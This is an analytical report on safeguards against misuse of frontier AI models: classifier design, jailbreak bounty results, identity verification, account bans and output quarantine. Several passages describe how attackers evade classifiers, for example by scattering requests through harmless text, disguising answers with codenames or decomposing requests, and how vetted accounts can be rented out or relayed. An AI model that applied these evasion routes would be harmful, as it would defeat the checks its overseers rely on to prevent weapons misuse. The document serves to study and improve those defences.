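Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples written by Claude, so it doesn't have to wait for real requests for help making nerve gas. The process starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what they should block, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude writes many requests and answers of each kind, and Anthropic has them translated into other languages and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. It adds a fixed set of harmless questions so that the classifiers don't learn to block everything that sounds like chemistry. When somebody finds a new kind of attack, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and train the classifiers again.

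The first version had one classifier that read the user's request and another that read the model's answer. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the result was weak evidence about how well a product people would want to use could resist jailbreaks.

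A lighter version was then tested on the 10,000 machine-written prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, so the classifiers caught about 95% of the attacks that had got past the model alone. They increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes.

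The participants had two advantages that a real attacker would lack. An automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody with a recipe for a nerve agent would have to try it to find out whether it worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them, and the participants' failed attempts would have given it five days of warning. This argument is reasonable, but the demonstration did not test it because nobody tried to stop the participants while they were learning.

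### A cheap check on everything and a careful check on a few

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. Some scattered a forbidden request through harmless text so that the input classifier did not flag it. Others got the model to disguise its answer. For example, a reader using the publisher's chatbot could have it call each suspect by the name of a fruit. A filter that checks only the answer would let "the pear did it" through, because nothing in the answer shows which suspect the pear is.

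These attacks make a model less capable, because it does worse work when it has to disguise that work. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Under two of these techniques it scored 49% and 32.3%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the second technique made the model barely useful for hard science. The difference between the two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage.

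The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing, so it can interpret the answer in light of the request. It cost 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

To reduce the cost, they divided the work into two stages. A cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to an expensive one. The cheap classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only leads to a closer look. In the final design, the cheap classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway as it reads and writes. At each token t, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

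z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t stands for the activations from all the model's layers, w for the weights and b for a constant. During training, the probe averages this score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd word cannot set it off, and converts the average z̄_t into a probability of harm:

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z̄_t))

An average score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 gives 95%.

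The probe is harder to train than the formula suggests, because the training data label each exchange as harmful or harmless as a whole, while the probe has to judge it token by token. Two conversations may open with the same innocent chemistry question, and only one may go on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to e^(z̄_t), so a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe then incurs almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless, but a large penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. This suits a live filter, where one alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

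The probe needs very little computing power. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, it takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe also makes different mistakes from the separate classifier, so the two work better together than either does alone. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

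Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. This is plausible for attackers who can't see the activations, but a probe that reads them still learns its rule from examples, like any other classifier. Used alone, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

### How well the second version held up

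Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of the system, again with eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
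|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the extra computing for the final system at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

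The company also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison overstates the improvement. The 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the final system reduced refusals by about a third. It also refused slightly more than the two intermediate systems.

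The gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests. If the final system were as easy to break per query as the old one, we would expect 198,000 queries to reveal about four high-risk vulnerabilities, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed in which Claude models the classifiers protected, what questions were used and what rewards were offered.

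Anthropic's claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system means that no technique got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Elsewhere the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain. Under that looser definition, the one high-risk vulnerability arguably qualifies, since it worked on at least six of the eight. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

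The hours spent matter most in judging whether jailbreaks take more effort than they are worth. The group spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, but the person who found it needed only 30 hours. An attacker can't count on being that quick or lucky. Still, 30 hours is less than a working week, so against a criminal group or a government, the developer depends much more on noticing the attack and on the quality of the answers the attacker gets.

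### What happens after a classifier triggers

Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model and Anthropic notifies the user, so an honest user still gets an answer. False positives therefore do less harm, which allows Anthropic to set its classifiers more strictly. Anthropic later extended the fallback to requests for help with developing frontier language models, according to a change log in its system card.

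The fallback is only as safe as the weaker model that answers blocked requests. At launch this was Opus 4.8, and by August Fable 5 was passing biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable in biology than Fable 5 and less useful to a malicious user. But as the company replaces its fallback models with better ones, attackers will get more from a blocked request. The notice to the user also shows an attacker which attempts triggered a classifier.

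The last layer works after the conversation is over. Both companies search past traffic for patterns that no single request would reveal. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of high-risk users to connect what they ask in separate conversations. Anthropic has set up a team to watch its channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and takes reports from outside researchers through a programme on HackerOne. Users give up some privacy for this. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 is available only to those who allow Anthropic to keep their data for 30 days.

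Monitoring works best against people who fail often, because each failure leaves a trace. It works less well against somebody who gets a working jailbreak from its inventor and succeeds on the first attempt. The company then has to recognise the misuse from the model's answers or from the damage they cause.

### The safety margin

The examples that Anthropic gives for its four categories of cyber use make it clearer where Fable 5's safety margin lies.

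| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to restrict access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
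| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware, responding to a break-in | Allow, although some requests fall within the margin |

Attackers and defenders both make requests that fall into these categories. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software, to test their own systems, but Anthropic blocks these techniques because attackers gain far more from them. In the high-risk category, the same request can come from an attacker or from a consultant the target has hired. The text of a request is poor evidence of who is asking or whether they have the target's permission.

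The boundary between the two dual-use categories also depends on other companies' products. Finding a flaw is high-risk if no other widely available model could find it, and low-risk if many could. The classifier therefore has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, sometimes before anyone knows it exists. The correct classification may change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Given this much uncertainty, it makes sense for the classifier to also block a margin of requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only those requests, and has to push much further to get an exploit or a piece of ransomware. Anthropic says the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, fell within this margin, which would mean the margin worked as intended.

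But a wide safety margin also increases the number of reported jailbreaks. If Anthropic had allowed Fable 5 to look for ordinary flaws in source code, much of what Amazon's researchers got from it would have counted as normal use. Because the company blocked such work as a precaution, each way around the block counted as a failure of its safeguards. A government that saw only the failure could easily think that users had gained access to the model's dangerous capabilities.

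The classifier that Anthropic added in June stops nearly every use of Amazon's technique, and the company says the few answers that still get through may be too vague to help an attacker. But Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix was worth the extra refusals. If other models could already do everything in the Amazon report, as Anthropic maintains, the classifier added little safety, and programmers had more harmless requests blocked mainly so that the model could return.

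### Who bears the cost

Layered filters take attackers more hours to get past, and they cost developers computing and lost business. Much of the remaining burden falls on people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. The low refusal rate in the Constitutional Classifiers++ paper is a poor guide to their experience. That rate, about one query in 2,000, is for a filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that covers weapons of mass destruction. Fable 5's classifiers have wider margins and cover more subjects, and they triggered in up to 5% of sessions at launch. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries. Both are also averages over all users, so neither shows how often the filters affect people whose work resembles an attack.

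The filters hindered biologists most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Mowshowitz called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic would otherwise have delayed the whole release by weeks or months to refine the classifier. In effect, biologists waited so that programmers and other users could start.

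Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts, described the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In August it reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors and nurses got more help with clinical tasks. Most of the fallbacks at launch had affected requests that Anthropic was willing to allow two months later. The episode supports the companies' claim that they can adjust written rules fairly quickly, but it also shows how crude a filter can be when a developer is in a hurry.

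Better rules will not remove all of the remaining burden on legitimate users. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some legitimate projects require dangerous steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier that reads only the conversation will have trouble distinguishing such a project from a weapons programme disguised as one.

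OpenAI's users have similar problems. Before releasing Astra, the company warned that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intends, and that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

### Safeguards at the end of 2026

Anthropic has kept the basic design of Fable 5 through two updates but has changed some of what it blocks. The company designed Fable 5.1 to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5 but to let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's system card. In June, the government had forced Fable 5 off the market over a technique that got the model to look for such vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit.

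Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company still offers one model with two sets of safeguards, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version. Anthropic now relies on its filters more than it did in June because the model behind them is more capable.

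OpenAI has added a margin that varies between users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This seems better than widening the margin for everybody, because most honest users keep their access and an attacker who raises suspicion gets less and less help. But it depends on accurate flags. A security researcher who tests unusual prompts may look much like an attacker, and a patient attacker can behave well until the attempt that matters, or start again with a new account.

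Newer models do not automatically resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and disclosed that resistance had got worse during development, so it adjusted the refusal boundary for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but thinks the adjustment only partly solved the problem. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against its new models because training that improves a model in one respect can weaken its refusals.

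An outside check caught one such weakness before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help somebody evade biosecurity screening. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused, although earlier models had refused in the same situation. Every variant refused with the full production safeguards on, so the classifiers were masking a failure in the model's own training. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request even with the classifiers off. Tests of the complete product alone would have shown a perfect score throughout, without revealing that it depended on a single layer.

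## The case for verifying who is asking

A consultant hired to break into a company's network and a criminal who wants to rob the company may ask an AI model for the same exploit in much the same words. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block both requests. According to Anthropic, the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

Supporters of verification therefore want evidence from outside the prompt, such as an identity document, a professional licence or confirmation from an employer. Anyone can type that they work for a hospital's security team, but it is much harder to get the hospital to confirm it.

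In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that better resistance to jailbreaks would not solve this problem. Wybitul gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so might someone trying to build a virus that escapes the immune system. Attackers can exploit such questions with a decomposition attack, splitting a request the model would refuse into ordinary questions it will answer. The model does what its developer intended at every step, so even a model that nobody could jailbreak would give the attacker the answers.

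### Matching answers to credentials

Wybitul's framework adapts access control, the computing practice of checking a user's permissions before opening a file. With help from experts, the developer sorts sensitive knowledge into categories by field and risk, and decides which credential gives access to each category. As the model generates an answer, a detector checks whether it falls into one of these categories. If it does and the user lacks the credential, the system can refuse and show the user which check to complete. If the detector's result is uncertain, the system can keep more detailed records or send the answer for extra review instead.

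Most knowledge would stay open to everyone. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic facts require no check, instructions for the gene-editing method CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Even a genuine passport reveals very little about what someone intends, so the check would mainly deter misuse and leave a record for investigators.

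Drawing up the categories would take a lot of work, because existing rules mostly classify whole organisms and compounds. Experts would have to divide the handling of a dangerous pathogen into parts, such as obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and using the equipment, and judge how often each part serves harmless and harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since it lists the precursors of weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

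Wybitul considers three kinds of detector, including separately trained models and classifiers. A developer could train a separate model for each set of permissions. This is robust because the forbidden knowledge is missing from the model, but it could mean maintaining dozens of models. A developer could also use classifiers like Anthropic's, which already work but are often weaker than the model they monitor, so an attacker may find a way to disguise a request that the model can decode but the classifier can't.

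The third and most original option is to store each category of knowledge in its own small module. In ordinary training, any example can adjust any of the model's parameters, so knowledge of virology spreads throughout the model. Gradient routing, a training method, limits which parameters a given example can adjust. Wybitul would first suppress the virology knowledge in an existing model and then train a new model to imitate the result. During this second step, examples about virology would adjust only a virology module, and the model would learn to switch that module on only when needed. A program outside the model would detect when the module switched on, check the user's permissions, and stop the answer if the user lacked permission for virology.

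If this worked, evading the detector would be pointless, because an attacker who kept the module switched off would lose the knowledge stored in it. But nobody had tested the combination when Wybitul proposed it. It also depends on the dangerous knowledge staying in the module, but a capable model might infer a good deal of virology from the general biology in the rest of its parameters.

The framework is easiest to justify when the developer applies it only to requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users then lose nothing and gain a way to get an answer, and safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough. Extending it to questions that models now answer freely would make decomposition attacks harder but inconvenience honest users. As an upper limit, Wybitul estimates from Claude usage data that a crude system requiring verification for everything about pathogens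 would affect 0.85% of queries. Those would include a large share of what some biologists ask.

Wybitul leaves several problems unresolved. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs, and the detector will make mistakes. Some credentials may be too hard to get, or may not exist in every country. The system would also link people's real names to their questions, which would create a risk of surveillance and leaks.

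### Letting institutions vouch for people

A developer in San Francisco is badly placed to judge whether a biologist in Lyon is honest. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes leaving much of that judgment to the biologist's employer. The proposal borrows from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify their customers' identities, refuse people on sanctions lists and watch for suspicious payments. It covers specialised AI tools that design proteins and predict their structure. Filtering these tools' output works especially badly because software can recognise a sequence that resembles a known pathogen but can't reliably predict whether a new sequence is dangerous.

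Researchers would apply through their university, hospital or company, which would confirm their identity and purpose and take responsibility for them. The tool's host would decide which institutions to trust, with stricter requirements for more dangerous tools. The host would also screen outputs and look for patterns over time that don't fit the stated purpose. If a flu vaccine researcher generated something resembling a viral protein, a reviewer would see that it fit their work and let them continue. The same output from someone who had claimed to study mitochondria would prompt a closer investigation, though only a person could suspend an account.

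An institution that kept vouching for people who misused a tool could lose access for all its staff. That threat gives institutions a strong reason to be careful, but possibly also a reason to hide misuse. Hosts would also share lists of excluded users so that those users could not move to another host.

Feldman and colleagues argue that people outside research institutions have little reason to use such tools alone. They exempt general chatbots because the public has many legitimate uses for them. The plan therefore fits a protein design program, or the restricted version of a large model, much better than it fits Fable 5.

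### Who gets Anthropic's restricted models

Anthropic at first chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. When it started Project Glasswing in April 2026, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a model of similar strength. It later added about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and chose them largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

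Few hospitals or small security firms would qualify on that basis. They can apply to a separate scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The scheme originally offered one level of reduced safeguards on Anthropic's weaker models. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
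| Work unlocked | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration, description of the work | Also evidence of a security programme or professional standing, and background checks on staff | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |
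| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An established testing firm applying for Red Team Access can cite an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

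Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and a few other uses. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a member who asks about pathogens meets the same filters as before. Members may use their access on their own organisation's systems, but need further approval to do security work for clients.

### OpenAI's version, and biology

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI's programme started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later gained more tiers. It is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's security product, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for individuals and organisations doing defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks and more advanced research.

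Blue reduces refusals on several models, including GPT-6 Sol, but by itself keeps the standard safeguards on the stronger GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Red reduces refusals on both and adds the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval beyond Red. The standard safeguards stay on until an administrator enables the reduced ones and the user or program requests them, which limits accidents and makes it clearer afterwards who asked for what.

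OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and log in with a small device called a physical security key. Paying for a large contract does not guarantee approval.

Both companies have similar arrangements for biology but have published less detail about them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, that gives professional researchers a Mythos model with safeguards suited to their work. The program had enrolled only its first participants when Fable 5.1 came out. It now gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.2.

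OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organisations. The applicant must prove its identity and describe research that fits its mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The applicant also promises to have channels for reporting misconduct, to name somebody responsible for managing insider threats, and to tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. If a breach of the terms harms a third party, the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs. OpenAI requires a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, its line for the most advanced biological work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service after a review of their biosafety and security controls.

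These programmes amount to a coarse version of Wybitul's framework. They give a verified account access to a whole kind of work, whereas Wybitul's framework would grant access to one category of knowledge at a time. Having fewer categories means fewer mistakes at the boundaries between them, but each approved account can do more harm.

### What banning an account achieves

Verification also affects people who attack a model's ordinary, restricted version. Developers ban accounts they catch doing this, but a ban matters only if the attacker can't easily get another account.

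Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt gets the account banned with probability d. An attempt can end in success, with probability p, or in failure and a ban, with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the attempt fails, the account survives, and the attacker is back at the start. The chance that the account succeeds before the developer bans it is therefore

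s = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.001 and d = 0.02, an account lasts about 48 attempts on average, and s is about 4.8%. Bans therefore reduce a persistent attacker's chance of eventually succeeding from 100% to about 4.8% if the attacker has only one account. An attacker with N accounts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, which is about 91% for 50 accounts.

| Success per attempt (p) | Ban per failure (d) | 1 account | 10 accounts | 50 accounts | Accounts needed on average |
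|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 4.8% | 39% | 91% | 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | about 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 201 |

In the first row, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average with or without bans. The bans only force the attacker to spread those attempts over about 21 accounts, so their value depends on the price of an account. If a throwaway account costs $5, the bans add about $100 to the price of a jailbreak. If an account that passes an identity check costs $1,000, they add about $21,000. These prices are invented, but the added cost is proportional to the actual price of an account.

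Accounts that don't require an identity check seem to be cheap. Anthropic says companies trying to copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts. An attacker with 5,000 accounts would have a 22% chance of success even if only one attempt in a million worked and 2% of failures led to a ban.

The formula wrongly treats accounts as independent, and the error can favor either side. The attacker learns from each ban and does better with the next account, but the developer can link accounts that share a payment card or a device and ban them together.

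Raising d also hurts honest people whose work triggers the classifiers. If the filters block a security researcher ten times a month, and each block carries the same 2% chance of a ban, the researcher has an 18% chance of losing the account within a month and a 91% chance within a year. A developer that knows who the researcher is can ask for an explanation before banning the account, so verification lets developers treat anonymous accounts strictly without driving out professionals.

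However, the current programmes mostly check people who want fewer safeguards. An Anthropic engineer said in June that an update to the company's identity checks applied only to "a small subset of users", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*. Somebody who is banned for attacking Fable from an unverified account may need little more than a new email address and a means of payment to return. To make returning harder, Anthropic would have to check every user, or at least every user who keeps triggering the classifiers. The second option would spare most people and focus the checks where failed attempts are most common.

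### Stolen accounts, rented accounts and insiders

p hardly matters for a vetted account. A member of Red Team Access can get an exploit by asking, without a jailbreak, so an attacker who controls such an account has already passed the main barrier. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

The companies have done the most about theft of credentials. A physical security key defeats an attacker who has only stolen a password. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals who don't set one up drop back to the standard models. Anthropic has made it much less useful to copy the digital keys that programs use to reach its models. In the lowest tier, these keys expire every seven days, and Anthropic will stop accepting them there on 15 December 2026. Members of the two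 higher tiers have to turn them off altogether.

These measures don't stop an owner who rents out an account and logs in for the customer. OpenAI forbids reselling access and passing on requests for others, but it can enforce this only when it notices a breach. It has one useful control for its strongest cyber model, which is to accept API requests only from IP addresses the organisation has registered. A dishonest member could still relay requests through an approved machine.

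Insiders are even harder to screen out, because the checks select for the skills and access that make an insider dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The scientist would presumably have passed the kind of institutional check that Feldman and colleagues describe. Background checks, limits on the number of users and named supervisors reduce this risk. Records of who asked for what make it easier to catch the culprit, but they help least against someone who expects to do irreversible harm before anyone reads them.

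The checks also establish who a user is more firmly than whether the user has permission. Anthropic asks red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. An accredited firm could make that promise honestly and still employ a tester who attacks a former client. Provenance, or evidence of what the user controls, would address permission more directly. Proof of owning a codebase is one example.

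The companies' pages describe no case in which a vetted user misused a model, but companies have little reason to mention one on a page that invites applications. The pages do report that OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. OpenAI did not say how many accounts the fault had affected or whether it had let in anybody who should have failed the check. The earlier report that a group with Chinese links had gained access to Mythos also suggests that limiting access to a short list of trusted partners does not guarantee that others are kept out, though little public evidence supports that report.

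### Why Anthropic could not check nationality

The export order of 12 June 2026 in effect required Anthropic to verify its users' nationality, because the company could have kept serving Americans only if it had been able to tell them apart from foreign nationals in real time.

A developer typically knows a user's email address, means of payment and approximate location. None of these shows citizenship, and location is misleading for a French engineer in Boston or an American student in Paris. A business customer may have thousands of employees under one contract, and people who use another company's app built on the model may never register with the developer. The identity checks that Anthropic now runs for cyber users would not be enough to establish citizenship either, because it accepts driving licences, which American states also issue to foreign residents.

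Supporters of verification can fairly reply that the order tested programmes on something none had been designed to do. Checks work when the developer decides in advance what it needs to know and collects it before granting access. Anthropic could have used its existing accounts to enforce an order limited to named organisations, and it later began to restore Mythos 5 on that basis. CNAS suggests identity checks as a response to some jailbreaks, but these would also be quick only if enough users had already completed them.

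The order also shows how a government could use such a system. A developer that records every user's nationality to keep out criminals can enforce a ban on foreigners within minutes.

### Privacy

To join these programmes, people have to hand over documents and let a company keep a record of their work. Anthropic keeps the data of Mythos users for 30 days by default. In June, some users objected to its identity checks because of its ties with Persona, a firm that verifies identities. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic said that it would not use the identity data to train models and that the data would be deleted within set limits.

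Some security teams have good reason to object, because a record of the flaws they are investigating would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on data that stays in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer also carries out any human review. This protects confidential work, but it leaves the employer to investigate a suspicious employee, and the employer may be embarrassed by the result or, in the worst case, involved.

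### Who is left out, and who decides

The requirements favour large organisations in countries friendly to the United States. Neither company lets freelance penetration testers use the tier designed for penetration testing. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more from abroad.

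Anthropic may turn an organisation away because of the laws where the organisation operates, the risk that somebody could divert the capability, or the risk that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but a defender in a country that raises them can do nothing about most of them, and attackers there will act whether or not the defender is approved.

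Automated checks can also turn away people whom other checks accept. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company reported that Anthropic's programme had approved them instantly, while OpenAI's kept rejecting them after they passed its identity check. Support staff said there was nothing they could do. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with OpenAI's rules, under which support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

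Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who cannot get the usual certificates, and Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher. Both ideas would help some outsiders, but they would also create more work and give impostors more ways to get in. For the basic exclusions, Feldman and colleagues would rely on published government lists, such as sanctions lists, which are more predictable than a company's private judgment. But the lists they name are American, and if hosts shared exclusions, someone banned by one host's mistake would be banned by all of them.

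The US government already helps decide who gets Anthropic's highest tier of access. Its involvement may be right where that access could be used to attack power grids, and officials know things about foreign organisations that a company doesn't. But whether a foreign utility is allowed to test its own defences with the best available model could then depend on a dispute like the one over the South Korean telecommunications firm.

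Anthropic's other reply is that many defenders need the results more than they need the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a particular output, such as a patch or an alert. Anthropic's own Claude Security scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person has to approve each fix. The customer cannot ask the Mythos model behind the scan to write an exploit. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

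This reaches people who would never pass the stricter checks, though the Claude Security scans are still limited to Anthropic's enterprise customers. It doesn't help a penetration tester who has to demonstrate that an attack works. The product is meant for code the customer owns, but anyone can download open-source code, and a ranked list of its flaws is useful to an attacker too.

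## The case for checking each output before release

In June 2026, Goertzel proposed separating users from the model for every risky answer, much as Claude Security does for code scans. The model writes whatever the user asks for, and the answer goes into quarantine. Other software works out what the answer would enable and whether this user may have it before the user sees anything.

Checking outputs depends less on how a request is worded. An attacker can present a break-in as homework or routine maintenance, but the resulting program still connects to the same machine and copies the same files. Anthropic's classifiers check answers as well as requests, but they are neural networks, and Goertzel argues that using a neural network as the judge brings back the original problem because attackers can manipulate it too. Goertzel would use neural networks to generate answers and logic to judge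 them.

### From quarantine to release

A monitor first screens each answer for risk, and most answers go straight to the user. If an answer looks risky, several tools translate it into a structured description of what it does, what resources it uses, and what the tools could not determine about it. For a program, the description might record that the code reads a password file and sends data to an outside address. For ordinary text, the description would express the text's meaning in logical form.

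The tools should use different methods. Several language models would each write their own formal description. Static analysers, which examine code without running it, would trace where data flows and identify which outside services the code calls. Other software would run the code in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no damage, and look for anything hidden or scrambled.

Any one tool can flag an answer as a problem, but Goertzel doesn't count a tool finding nothing as evidence that the answer is safe. The answer may be harmless, or the tool may have checked the wrong thing. Anything the tools can't analyse also counts as a risk.

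A layer of probabilistic logic combines the descriptions with policy rules, the user's earlier requests, and provenance, such as a verified identity or proof of owning a codebase. The system then releases, alters or withholds the answer. An altered answer goes through the checks again, since deleting a dangerous passage may leave the same information in a later comment.

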